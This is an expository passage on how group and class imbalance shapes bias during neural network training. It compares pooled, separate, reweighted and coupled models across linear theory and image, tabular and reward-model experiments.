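In an experiment with a 60 to 1 imbalance, the network's recall, the share of a class it got right, rose to 1 for the majority class and fell to 0 for the minority class within the first pass through the data. When Francazi and colleagues divided each class's gradient by its length before adding the gradients together, minority recall no longer dropped. After about 200 passes, this version had overtaken the best performance ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500 passes.

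The same correction fails when training uses small random batches, which is the usual practice. At a ratio of 60 to 1, a batch of 128 contains about two minority examples. The average of their gradients points in a fairly random direction, and rescaling it to full length doesn't correct the direction. Filling every batch with equal numbers from each class did prevent the drop.

A network can also favour the majority before it makes much use of its inputs. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) gives exact solutions for linear networks that first learn the best constant answer, which leans heavily towards the majority when classes are imbalanced.

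All this concerns rare labels, but the groups compared so far can be the same size and have the same mix of labels. Francazi and colleagues suggest a connection between the two cases. Their formula depends on the ratio of gradient lengths, and they expect a difference in difficulty to affect that ratio much as a difference in the number of examples does. If difficulty mattered a great deal, rescaling the gradients should still help after the batches have been balanced, but it did so in only some of their experiments.

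### Solutions that ignore the minority

Bachoc and colleagues study both the path of training and its endpoint. They write the total loss as $L = L_1 + L_0$, where $L_1$ is the sum of the majority's losses and $L_0$ the sum of the minority's, each divided by the total number of examples. $L_0$ is therefore small when the minority is small.

A solution here is a set of weights at which the gradient is zero. Under certain conditions, each solution $\hat\theta$ of the total loss has exactly one partner $\hat\theta_1$ that solves the majority's loss alone, and

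$$\lVert \hat\theta - \hat\theta_1 \rVert \le \frac{4\tau}{\delta}$$

The symbol $\tau$ is an upper bound on both the gradient and the curvature of the minority loss, where curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The symbol $\delta$ is a lower bound on the majority loss's curvature in every direction, wherever that loss's gradient is small. The bound is tight when $\tau$ is small and $\delta$ is large, so that the minority has little influence on the weights and the majority strongly constrains them. In linear regression, this happens when the minority has few examples or when its features vary little compared with the majority's.

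Suppose a model has one weight, whose best value is 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority. Both groups have the same feature variance, and the minority makes up 3 per cent of the data. The weight that minimizes the total loss is then 0.03. A step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority's loss, except between 0 and 0.03, where it raises the majority's loss.

The same holds for more complicated models. Bachoc and colleagues prove that training can raise the majority's loss only within $2\tau/\delta$ of a majority-only solution. The minority's loss can't rise in these small regions, because the sum of the two losses is falling. The region where training raises the minority's loss is much larger. In the one-weight example, it runs from 0.03 to 1. If the weight starts at 2, the model improves for both groups until the weight reaches 1, where it fits the minority perfectly. The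 minority's loss then rises steadily until the weight stops at 0.03.

Training can improve a model for both groups even when the region that favours the majority is large. For example, a model that starts at −2 improves for both groups until it reaches 0. If the groups follow the same rule, there may be no conflict between them.

Bachoc and colleagues call the last stretch of training, from the majority-only solution to the full one, "debiasing". The term is apt for a network flexible enough to fit both groups. In the one-weight model, however, the full solution leaves the minority with 94 per cent of the error it had under the majority-only solution, and further training will not reduce that error.

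### How long the last stretch takes

The theory also gives a minimum time for this stretch. If $\Lambda$ is the largest curvature of the total loss, getting from the majority-only solution to within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the original distance from the full solution takes at least

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

In an example with one weight and a step size of 0.01, a model takes about 525 steps to reach the majority-only solution when the minority's loss has a hundredth of the majority's curvature, and about 990 when it has a ten-thousandth. In both cases, covering nine-tenths of the remaining distance takes about 230 more steps, so the guaranteed extra time hardly depends on the imbalance. The guarantee applies only to what Bachoc and colleagues call an unlucky path, one that passes exactly through the majority-only solution.

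Researchers trained a ResNet-18 on cars and trucks from CIFAR-10, with the cars cut to about 3 per cent of the data. They first used only the loss on the trucks, the majority, then switched to the total loss and trained until the weights settled. This took an average of 469 epochs, or passes through the data, over 30 runs. The weights changed by only 0.6 per cent of their overall length.

That figure is less striking than it looks, because most of the combined length of a ResNet-18's weights, of which there are about 11 million, probably comes from their random starting values. Almost any amount of learning would look small compared with that length. A better comparison would be the distance the weights had already moved from their random start to the majority-only solution.

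The theorem doesn't strictly apply to this network either. It requires the loss to have curvature in every direction, but the loss of a network with 11 million weights trained on roughly 5,000 pictures is flat in many directions. The experiments used no weight penalty. A small one would supply the missing curvature, but it would also make $\delta$ tiny and the bound useless.

From an ordinary random start, the network took 140 epochs to get 99 per cent of the minority's training pictures right, compared with 600 when it started from the unlucky majority-only solution. Someone who stopped training when overall accuracy reached 99 per cent would have stopped after 100 epochs, before accuracy on the minority reached that level.

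In a larger set of experiments, Bachoc and colleagues kept only a fraction of one CIFAR-10 class and left the other nine unchanged. They recorded how many more epochs the rare class needed to reach 90 per cent training accuracy, as a percentage of the epochs overall accuracy needed to reach the same level.

| Network | Parameters | Plain SGD, 1% kept | AdamW, 1% kept | Plain SGD, 30% kept | AdamW, 30% kept |
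|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450 | 326 | 166 | 214 |
| VGG11 | 9 million | 291 | 401 | 114 | 169 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292 | 465 | 113 | 209 |
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 157 | 369 | 68 | 219 |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145 | 220 | 64 | 172 |

The delay was usually shorter in larger networks. AdamW often reached the overall target sooner, but the rare class's relative delay was longer in nine of the ten comparisons. The relative delay also depends on the target. For ResNet-18 with plain SGD and 1 per cent kept, raising the target from 90 to 99 per cent cut the delay from 292 to 61 per cent, presumably because overall accuracy took much longer to reach 99 per cent.

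In Adult, a table of census records used to predict income, the minority was high-income women, at 3 per cent of the training set. TabNet, a neural network for tables, needed 416 per cent more training for them to reach 90 per cent. On satellite pictures of rivers and highways, where the minority was unusually blue images, the delay was 45 per cent.

These are all accuracies on training data. The results for XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes, show why that matters:

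| Training time on Adult | Minority, training | Minority, test | Everyone else, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 55.3% | 52.6% | 88.1% |
| 7.7 seconds | 67.3% | 60.0% | 87.8% |
| 38 seconds | 79.9% | 59.8% | 87.2% |
| 83 seconds | 85.3% | 59.6% | 86.8% |

Bachoc and colleagues describe a late catch-up on both training and test data. Here, nearly all of the catch-up on test data had happened by the second row. In the remaining 75 seconds, the model memorised high-income women from the training set, which didn't improve its predictions for new high-income women and made them slightly worse for everyone else. Training until the minority caught up would therefore have been a bad rule to follow in this case.

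None of these numbers is an amplification ratio, because the baseline is either a model trained on the majority alone or the time that overall accuracy takes, never a model trained on the minority alone. A minority-only model would often be pointless, because most of these minorities have a single label. In the two-class task, the minority appears to be the cars, so the majority-only network has seen only trucks and can answer "truck" every time. The 469 epochs would then measure how long the network takes to unlearn a constant answer, which is a different question from whether pooling two groups hurts one of them.

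### The favoured group can change

Jain and colleagues track a linear classifier as it trains on two groups, each a cloud of points with its own labelling rule. The classifier learns from one new example at a time to reduce its squared error. When there are many features, three kinds of quantity describe its progress: how well it lines up with each group's rule, how well it lines up with the direction between the two clouds, and how large its weights are. Each follows a formula made of decaying exponentials, so we can work out which settles first.

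If the group centres are far apart and most examples in one group are positive while most in the other are negative, the classifier can do well by guessing which group an example belongs to. It learns to use group membership over a time proportional to $1/(v+\Delta)$ and the actual rule over a time proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $v$ is the squared distance of each centre from the overall middle and $\Delta$ is the average feature variance. With $v = 16$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, it learns to use group membership 161 times faster. Group membership alone classifies 90 per cent of the points correctly in this case, but the classifier later relies on it much less and uses the rule instead.

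If the clouds share a centre, there is no such clue, and the group with more widely spread features has the early advantage. Take a group with 80 per cent of the data and a variance of 0.1, and another with 20 per cent and a variance of 1. If their rules are similar, the second group's error at first falls about $\sqrt{1/0.1} \approx 3.2$ times as fast, despite its size. With small steps, however, the classifier ends up closer to the rule of whichever group has the larger value of

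$$\text{share of the data} \times \sqrt{\text{feature variance}}$$

This product is 0.25 for the first group and 0.20 for the second, so the favoured group changes during training. The same product determines which group has the lower risk in the one-feature regression, where the weights are already at their optimum.

When the groups have separate centres, the classifier can first favour the group with more imbalanced labels, then the group with more widely spread features, and finally the group with the larger product. The favoured group can therefore change twice during training.

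Group size matters last here, while in the work of Francazi and colleagues it matters most at the start. The two results are compatible because a rare label is at a disadvantage immediately, when the classifier can do well by ignoring it. A small group with the usual mix of labels has no such early disadvantage, since the classifier first learns what the two rules have in common. Group size starts to matter once the classifier has to choose between the rules.

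Jain and colleagues found these changes in small neural networks too. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated. The groups were the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and brightness stood in for feature variance. The brighter group led early in training and the larger group led late. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the relative size of the groups barely affected the curves until near the end of training. When they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network on celebrity faces from CelebA, the leading group changed during training for some pairs of target and group attributes but not for several others.

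They didn't train separate models, but their result implies that the amplification ratio can depend heavily on when training stops. Whenever one group overtakes the other, the pooled gap passes through zero. A model stopped at that moment would have a ratio of zero, though a little more training could put the overtaking group well ahead.

### Stopping time in the ridge theory

The theory of pooled and separate ridge models solves for the final weights directly, so it does not describe how they change during training. Subramonian and colleagues represent training time $t$ by setting the ridge penalty to $\lambda = 1/t$. This works because gradient descent and ridge regression both learn strong patterns before weak ones as $t$ grows. In a direction where the training features have variance $s$, gradient descent from zero has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-st}$ of the fitted weight by time $t$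 (in suitable units), and ridge regression with $\lambda = 1/t$ gives a fraction $st/(1+st)$. Both fractions rise from near 0 to near 1, and at $st = 1$ they are 0.63 and 0.50.

Subramonian and colleagues justify the substitution by citing a proof by Ali and colleagues that gradient descent's risk is at most 1.69 times the matching ridge risk. This bound supports using ridge to approximate a single risk, but gives much weaker support for using it to approximate the gap between two groups' risks. If two groups have ridge risks of 1.0 and 1.2, a factor of up to 1.69 on each would allow either group to have the higher risk under gradient descent.

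With three features for every four examples ($\varphi = 0.75$) and equal label noise, they report that the ratio is close to 1 early in training for models of every size. It then generally rises and levels off in models with more parameters than examples, and falls and levels off in models with fewer. When the numbers of parameters and examples are nearly equal, the ratio first drops below 1 and then rises above it.

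The table gives the solutions to their equations for the running example, with feature variances of 2 and 1. The small model has half as many parameters as examples. The very large model is equivalent to plain ridge regression.

| Training time $t$ | Small: separate gap | Small: pooled gap | Small: ratio | Very large: separate gap | Very large: pooled gap | Very large: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
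| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.14 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4.30 | 1.78 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 2.49 | 5.8 |
| no limit | infinite | 2.03 | 0 | 0.33 | 3.07 | 9.2 |

The ratio starts at 1 only because the pooled and separate models are untrained and all predict zero for everyone. With either kind of model, each group's risk is then the variance of its noiseless labels, which is 4 in one group and 3 in the other.

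The small model's ratio falls mostly because its separate models are at their interpolation threshold and get much worse with training. The pooled gap doubles over the same period.

The very large model ends with strong amplification, as reported, but the ratio first rises to about 1.3 and falls below 1 before beginning a long climb. Most of that climb comes after the pooled model's average risk has reached its minimum, near $t = 2$. At that point the groups' risks are 1.69 and 1.35, compared with 2.20 and 1.73 for separate models with the same penalty, so pooling helps both groups. The ratio there is about 0.7. By $t = 10$ both pooled risks have risen. In this example, choosing the stopping time by the usual method, average error on held-out data, would therefore avoid amplification even if no one checked for it.

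Subramonian and colleagues suggest choosing a penalty or stopping time that balances overall error against amplification. Training separate models for every candidate value takes a lot of compute, so they propose checking just the two ends of the range where the ratio only rises or only falls. For the very large model here, the ends are 1.0 and 9.2, and the best values lie between them.

### The conflict with the image experiments

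Under the ridge theory, a model large enough to fit its training data should amplify bias most at the end of training. But in Bell and Sagun's 30 CIFAR-100 tasks, the amplification ratio for a ResNet-18, which is large enough, peaked near 1.2 early in training and then declined. Weight decay hardly affected the ratio.

The decline may be partly noise, since it is less than twice the standard error of the ResNet-18 slope. But the errors at different times come from the same tasks and should be largely correlated, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the decline.

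The choice of denominator is a better candidate explanation for the early peak. In their plot for the main CIFAR-100 task, Bell and Sagun compare the pooled gap at each moment in training with one fixed separate gap, taken from networks each trained on a single group, whereas the theory compares pooled and separate models at the same moment. If the ratios for the 30 tasks also use a fixed separate gap, an early peak could appear even if pooling had no effect.

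Suppose each group's accuracy follows the same curve in the pooled network as in a network trained on that group alone. The easy group climbs from 50 per cent towards 95, and the hard group climbs from 50 towards 80 at a fifth of the speed. Early in training, the easy group is at 89 per cent and the hard group at 60, a gap of 29 points. The final gap is 15 points. Dividing the pooled network's current gap by the final gap gives 1.9 at this stage, and the ratio falls to 1 as the hard group approaches 80 per cent. Dividing it instead by the gap between the separately trained networks at the same point in training gives 1 throughout.

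On this reading, the early peak shows only that the model learns easy groups sooner, and amplification should be measured at the plateau. The peak would then also be weaker evidence that groups compete during training.

In these comparisons, equal training time can mean equal epochs or equal steps. The pooled set is twice the size of each separate one, so with batches of 128, the pooled network takes twice as many steps in the same number of epochs. At equal $t$ in the theory, both kinds of model have taken the same number of steps. If the two groups had nothing in common, the pooled network would need about twice as many steps to make the same progress on each.

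The theory and the image experiments also measure different things at the start of training. An untrained classifier is right about half the time on both groups of a balanced two-label task, so its accuracy gap is close to zero. The untrained ridge model has a gap of 1, which comes from the labels. The theory's early ratio of 1 therefore has no counterpart in the image experiments, and the disagreement that matters is about later training.

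The theory may be leaving out something important here. In the running example, every feature within a group has the same variance, so a group has no simple patterns to learn first and no complicated ones to learn later, whereas photographs have both. It is also possible that a ResNet after 500 epochs still behaves like a ridge model with a sizeable penalty, since it predicts new pictures well despite fitting its training set. The very large model's ratio also rises and falls early, before its long climb, but it falls to 0.7 while the network's stayed above 1, so the resemblance is only partial.

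The weight decay result is harder to reconcile with the ridge theory, in which a stronger penalty and a shorter training time are interchangeable. Either both should change the ratio or neither should, but in the ResNet-18 only training time did. One likely reason is that a standard ResNet rescales its internal signals after each convolution, so shrinking a convolution's weights leaves the network's output almost unchanged. Weight decay then acts more like a change in step size than a limit on what the network can learn.

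A result from Jain and colleagues fits this explanation. In a plain two-layer network, a weight decay of 0.1 changed which group was ahead at the end of training. They attribute the change to the smaller weights, which suit the group with the wider features.

A simple experiment could settle the denominator question by comparing both kinds of network on the same CIFAR-100 tasks, using copies saved at matching epochs and again at matching numbers of steps. If the early peak appeared in both comparisons, the ridge theory would be wrong about the timing of amplification in image networks. If the peak disappeared, the remaining conflict would be about size, since amplification is modest in a fully trained ResNet but ninefold in a fully trained ridge model.

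## When pooling helps, and what narrows the gap

Data from other groups can sometimes make up for a shortage of data about one group, though longer training can't. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues worked out when this happens in their teacher-mixture model of two overlapping clouds of points.

### Two clouds and two rules

Every example in the teacher-mixture model has $d$ features and belongs to one of two groups. For group $s$, the features and label follow

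$$x \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\pm\frac{v}{\sqrt d},\; \Delta_s I\Big), \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{w_s^\top x}{\sqrt d} + b_s\Big)$$

One group takes the plus sign and the other the minus sign, so the centres of the clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin. The vector $w_s$ is each group's labelling rule, which physicists call the teacher, and the threshold $b_s$ controls how many of the group's labels are positive. A single linear classifier with a ridge penalty has to approximate both rules.

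The similarity of the rules, $q = w_1^\top w_2/d$, is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The quantity $m_s = w_s^\top v/d$ measures how closely a rule lines up with the direction between the clouds. When it is positive for both groups, most labels in one group are positive and most in the other are negative. The other controls are each group's share of the data, its feature variance $\Delta_s$ and the number of examples per feature. The measure of bias is the accuracy on one group divided by the accuracy on the other, with a warning level of 0.8 borrowed from American employment guidelines.

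The bias is worst when one group is small and the rules differ. But the classifier can also perform poorly on the smaller group when the rules are identical, if $m_s$ is positive and data are scarce, because it overfits to the larger group. More data removes the bias caused by overfitting, but not the bias caused by different rules.

Feature variance can outweigh group size. In one experiment with identical rules, a group with only 10 per cent of the data could have the higher accuracy if its cloud was narrow enough. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues explain that a concentrated group needs fewer examples. A more specific explanation is that most of the narrow group's labels are the same, so it is easy to classify from its position alone. With $m_s = 0.5$, as in that experiment, and a threshold of zero, 76 per cent of a group's labels are the same when its variance is 0.5, and 94 per cent are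 when its variance is 0.1. If $m_s$ and the thresholds were zero, a shared rule would give both groups the same accuracy whatever their variances, because stretching a cloud around the origin doesn't change the sign of any prediction.

In the drug-trial example, women are the more variable group, so a trial may need more women than men to serve both equally well.

### When a small group gains from the pool

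Sarao Mannelli and colleagues compared pooled with split training by giving one group 10 per cent of the data, keeping the variances equal and varying the amount of data at several levels of similarity between the groups' rules. When the rules were similar enough, pooling made predictions for the small group more accurate than split training did, except when data were very scarce. Pooling also helped the large group at intermediate amounts of data, but not once that group had enough examples of its own.

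The geometry gives a rough estimate of how similar the groups' rules must be for pooling to help. If the clouds share a centre, two rules with similarity $q$ agree on a fraction $1 - \arccos(q)/\pi$ of the examples, which is about 80 per cent for $q = 0.8$ and about 56 per cent for $q = 0.2$. A pooled classifier that has mostly learned the large group's rule will therefore get roughly 80 per cent of the small group right when $q = 0.8$. Pooling helps the small group until a model trained only on that group is more accurate. With unlimited data that model would be perfect, so the gain must eventually disappear unless the rules are identical.

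Linear regression gives exact thresholds. In the earlier example with 1,000 examples, 50 features and an 80 to 20 split, let $D^2$ again be the mean squared difference between the rules' answers, with a noise variance of 1. Pooling lowers the small group's risk when $D^2$ is below 0.43 and the large group's when it is below 0.29. With 10,000 examples the thresholds are 0.032 and 0.031. Both approach

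$$D^2 = \frac{\sigma^2\varphi}{p_1p_2}$$

as data become plentiful, so pooling then helps both groups or neither. The classifier behaves differently, since the small group goes on gaining after the large one has stopped. This is probably because squared error punishes a small group heavily for a compromise that ignores it, whereas the error rate of a classifier grows only in proportion to the angle between its weights and the true rule.

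The tests on real data support the theory on group size, but they didn't compare pooled with split training. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues took 20,000 faces from CelebA, described each by features from a pretrained network, and trained a logistic classifier to detect wavy hair. The groups were people with and without lipstick, and both had the same mix of labels. As one group's share of a fixed-size training set rose, its error fell, the other group's rose, and the two error curves crossed. The same happened with data from an American survey of medical spending, where the groups were older and younger people.

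Wavy hair was a favourable example, chosen because its curves were symmetric. For other attributes, the curves crossed elsewhere. The teacher-mixture model can reproduce all these patterns with suitable settings. That flexibility makes the match a weaker test of the model, especially since nobody measured the settings first and then used them to predict a curve.

The earlier skin-lesion experiment gives slight evidence of positive transfer. The pooled network did as well on the darkest skin as the separate network did, though it trained on only a third as many images of that skin. The images of lighter skin apparently made up for the missing two-thirds.

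### What separate models cost

The idea of deploying a model for each group goes back at least to *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017). Its method trains several classifiers for each group, which differ in how many people they label positive, and then picks the combination, one per group, that minimises a joint loss. This loss can reflect fairness as well as accuracy, and if it meets a mild condition, standard training software can find the solution. Because small groups would lack data, the paper also proposes transfer learning, which here means using other groups' data to help train a group's classifier.

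*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) gives a different argument for separating the groups. It accepts that one classifier could in principle serve everyone by using the features that determine the label, but simplicity bias may lead training towards simpler features that work only for the majority. Separate output layers, each trained on a different part of the data, can then lower the worst group's risk.

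When groups share a rule, training a separate model for each wastes data, and averaging those models recovers only part of the loss. In one example, two equal groups have the same feature variance, a noise variance of 1 and one feature for every four examples overall. Each separate least-squares model has a risk of 1.00, the average of the two models has a risk of 0.50, and the pooled model has a risk of 0.33. This agrees with the earlier result of Ramchandran and Mukherjee, whose simulations with 500 examples per group matched their theory.

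A flexible network trained on pooled data may still treat the groups separately. In the experiments with missed diagnoses, only one sex's labels had errors in one chest X-ray dataset, yet accuracy also fell for the other sex. Jones and Glocker suggest that the network learned a separate mapping for each sex, which left fewer useful examples for the group with correct labels. If so, a pooled model can have the main disadvantage of separate models.

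*Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) describes the usual choice in healthcare regression. Separate penalised models suit groups that are quite distinct, while a single model with an indicator for group membership is enough if the groups differ only by a constant amount. Many real cases fall between these two, so later methods share some of the weights or choose the groups differently.

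### Choosing the groups

In 2019, Ustun, Liu and Parkes proposed two conditions for using separate models. Every group should do at least as well with its own model as with the pooled one (rationality), and at least as well as it would with any other group's model (envy-freeness). Their method grows a tree that divides people by several sensitive attributes at once, and looks for the division that best satisfies both conditions.

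Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, keep the two conditions but do not use sensitive attributes. They simultaneously train a small network to sort people into groups by their other features and a logistic classifier for each group. The table compares their method's overall test accuracy with that of a single model and of two models trained separately on groups defined by race, sex or age.

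| Dataset | Cases | One pooled model | Split by attribute | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (sex) | 1,000 | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
| Violent reoffending (race) | 4,743 | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| Bank marketing (age) | 45,211 | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |
| Adult income (race) | 48,842 | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |

Splitting by attribute lowered accuracy in all four datasets, and by far the most in the smallest, the German credit dataset, as expected if the separate models had too little data. Only the German difference is clearly larger than the variation between runs. That result looks odd because about 70 per cent of the people in the dataset are good credit risks, so approving everyone would have been more accurate than using the two split models. Those models may have been badly trained as well as short of data, since the reported settings allow only three passes through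 the training set.

The learned split did better than one model everywhere, but two linear classifiers can also fit more complicated patterns than one. Simply clustering the Adult data by similarity and training a classifier for each cluster gave 82.9 per cent, achieving most of the improvement.

"Without harm" refers to groups that the method creates itself, each of which may mix people of different races and sexes. Cai and colleagues train their models to do well on the two conditions on average, which doesn't guarantee that every group meets them. Their main results don't include accuracy by race or sex, so they can't show whether the method helped the people whom the pooled model served worst.

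A mixture of experts makes the division gradual. It consists of several small networks, the experts, and a gating network that decides how much each expert counts for a given case. In Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity*, the gate receives sensitive attributes but the experts don't. Training minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{average}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{worst}}$$

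where $L_{\text{worst}}$ is the highest loss among the groups that the gate has formed and $\alpha$ is 0.05. Unlike Cai and colleagues, they then test the result on groups defined by sensitive attributes.

| Dataset | Network without sensitive attributes | Network with them | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 0.830 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| Crime rates | 0.0326 | 0.0285 | 0.0271 |
| Census survey | 0.0053 | 0.0046 | 0.0047 |

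These are squared errors on the worst-off group, so lower is better. The mixture improves on networks that don't use sensitive attributes, which is the comparison Liu and colleagues emphasise. An ordinary pooled network gets most of that improvement just by receiving those attributes as inputs. The mixture improves on that network by about 5 per cent on crime rates, under 1 per cent on law school and not at all on the census data.

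A linear version, which fits a regression to each hidden group, reduced the worst group's error by about 11 per cent in simulations with four true groups. On the real datasets it sometimes failed to converge, or gave the groups almost the same weights, which made it in effect a pooled regression.

### Specialists for minority preferences

A newer case is the reward model, which predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use its scores to train a language model. People disagree about what makes a good answer, so a reward model trained on everyone's choices tends to learn the most common preferences. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this on two datasets in *PAFO*. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15 per cent of users whose preferences had the least support among other users. In DSP, it consisted of three preference types, each held by 5 per cent of users.

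The pooled model predicted minority choices much less accurately, even though it received each user's identity and past choices. Training it further on minority data alone produced a model specialized for the minority group.

| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
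| Pooled, minority weighted more | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

If minority users used the specialist and everyone else used the pooled model, the gap on Personal-LLM would shrink from 19.0 points to 2.6. On DSP, the minority would go from 8.7 points behind to 4.3 ahead. A pooled gap so much wider than the gap between specialists looks like strong amplification, but comparing the two doesn't give quite the usual ratio, because the specialist was trained on everyone's data before it specialised. This may be why it worked so well, since it kept what the groups have in common and then had to learn only the differences.

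Using specialists requires knowing each user's group. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a single model to imitate the pooled model on majority data and the specialists on minority data. This model, PAFO, needs no group labels when it is used and was slightly better than the pooled model for both groups on both datasets. But it kept only about 30 to 40 per cent of the specialist's advantage for the minority. The tables give no error bars, so the majority's gain of 0.3 points on DSP is best read as no change.

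### Helping the worse-off group or shrinking the gap

The remedy that narrows the gap most may not help the worse-off group most, as linear regression shows. The next table uses the same 1,000 examples, 800 of them from the large group, and rules that differ by $D^2 = 1$.

| Training | Risk, large group | Risk, small group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Pooled | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
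| Pooled, with 200 more examples of the small group | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pooled, with the small group's weight doubled | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Pooled, with the small group's weight quadrupled | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Two coupled models | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

In ordinary training, extra examples from the small group reduce the random error in the model's weights and move the compromise towards that group's rule. Reweighting multiplies the loss on the small group's examples, so it moves the compromise in the same way but adds no information. Adding new data and doubling the loss weight therefore produce almost the same gap, though both groups do slightly better with the new data.

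Quadrupling the small group's weight nearly closes the gap and cuts that group's risk by almost half. But the large group's risk more than triples, and the small group would still do a little better with its own model. If both groups followed the same rule, the pooled model would not have to compromise between them, and quadrupling the weight would raise both groups' risk from 0.05 to 0.08 by making the model depend too much on 200 noisy examples.

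Bell and Sagun tried both remedies on FairFace, where the pooled network was least accurate on black-annotated faces. They had discarded some faces to make the groups equal in size. In the first experiment, they restored all the discarded black-annotated faces, which gave that group about 1.6 times as many images as each of the others. The gap to every other group shrank substantially. In the second, they kept the balanced data but doubled the probability of sampling a black-annotated face during training, which reduced the gap by less.

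They report only the gaps, so neither experiment shows directly whether accuracy on black-annotated faces rose. With seven groups, the extra images raised that group's share of the training data from 14 to 21 per cent, while double sampling raised its share of the draws to 25 per cent. The extra images had the larger effect even though they gave the group less weight. If the remedies had worked only by giving this group more weight at the others' expense, double sampling should have had the larger effect, so the new faces probably did improve accuracy on the group they came from.

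Bell and Sagun recommend going beyond the usual advice to balance a dataset and collecting more data for whichever group is harder for the chosen model to learn. The harder group differs between models, so a dataset designed for one model may be wrong for another.

Reweighting helped the minority in the reward-model experiments by about 3 points on each dataset. The majority lost 2 points on DSP but gained almost 1 on Personal-LLM. Reweighting was less successful in the teacher-mixture model. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues varied the weight on the smaller group and the weight on positive labels, and tracked six definitions of fairness. The best setting usually differed from one definition to another. For several definitions the best settings nearly coincided, but there the gap narrowed while accuracy fell sharply in both groups.

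### Coupled models

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues proposed a compromise between one model and two. Each group has its own weights, and a penalty pulls the two sets of weights together:

$$L_1(w_1) + L_2(w_2) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\lVert w_1\rVert^2 + \lVert w_2\rVert^2\big) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w_1 - w_2\rVert^2$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the models are separate, and as $\gamma$ grows they merge into one. Cross-validation sets $\gamma$, the strength of the coupling, by testing candidate values on held-out data. The small group's model can then start from the large group's weights and move away from them as far as the small group's data justify.

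In the regression example, coupling with the best value of $\gamma$ gives both groups a lower risk than either pooled or separate training. It leaves a gap of 0.18, compared with 0.05 when the small group's weight is quadrupled. Someone who judged the methods by the gap alone would choose reweighting, even though the small group's risk is higher with reweighting (0.37) than with coupling (0.24).

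The teacher-mixture model gave similar results. One coupling strength came close to the best value for all six fairness measures and minimised the accuracy gap without hurting the larger group. A test on the CelebA faces showed the same pattern, though Sarao Mannelli and colleagues call it preliminary. All these results are for linear classifiers, whose weights can be meaningfully compared directly. In deep networks, two very different sets of weights can compute the same function, so the penalty would need to be adapted, for example by starting both networks from the same network trained on the pooled data.

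### When group identity is missing or off limits

Coupled models, like separate ones, require a group label for every new case, whereas reweighting and extra data require labels only for the training set. Speech and face recognition systems have to work without labels for people's race and gender. Dividing people by every combination of race, sex and age also soon produces groups too small to train on, as Cai and colleagues point out.

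Group labels may also be wrong. When Sarao Mannelli and colleagues assigned some training examples to the wrong group, coupled models still worked well until about a quarter of the assignments were wrong. Beyond that, no single coupling strength did well on all the fairness measures. Reweighting reduced the accuracy gap only at extreme settings that badly hurt the larger group. Crowd workers' guesses about race, as in FairFace, could plausibly be wrong that often for some groups.

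The law may rule out group-specific models even when the labels are good. According to Fallah and colleagues, the common reading of American lending law mentioned earlier concerns the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits lending decisions based on attributes such as race or sex. They say that in hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act "discourages" group-specific models, and that automated screening systems typically apply one model to all applicants. Neither description amounts to an explicit ban on separate models, and both are limited to lending and employment in the United States. They don't cover, for example, a hospital choosing between pooled and separate models for reading scans.

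Mixtures of experts may conflict with rules that restrict the use of sensitive attributes. Liu and colleagues withhold these attributes from the experts because of such restrictions, but the attributes still determine each expert's weight, so two people who differ only in race can get different predictions. PAFO doesn't use a group label after training, but it uses each user's identity and history, which may reveal much the same information.

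If all groups must share one model, the developer can still choose how much each group's errors count and how much data to collect from each. Fallah and colleagues treat these as separate decisions. A lender with 90 per cent of its applicants in one group might weight the groups 90 to 10, or equally if it doesn't want the larger group to dominate. Once it has fixed the weights, it collects data only to estimate more accurately the compromise they define.

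The best way to divide the collection effort then depends on what the lender already knows. If it knows how applicants' characteristics are distributed in each group, it should collect more repayment records from groups that count for more in its objective and have more variable data. If it has to learn those distributions from the same records, and the groups' rules differ greatly, it should collect similar numbers from each group, even when it cares more about one of them, because an uneven sample could push the model away from the compromise the lender chose.
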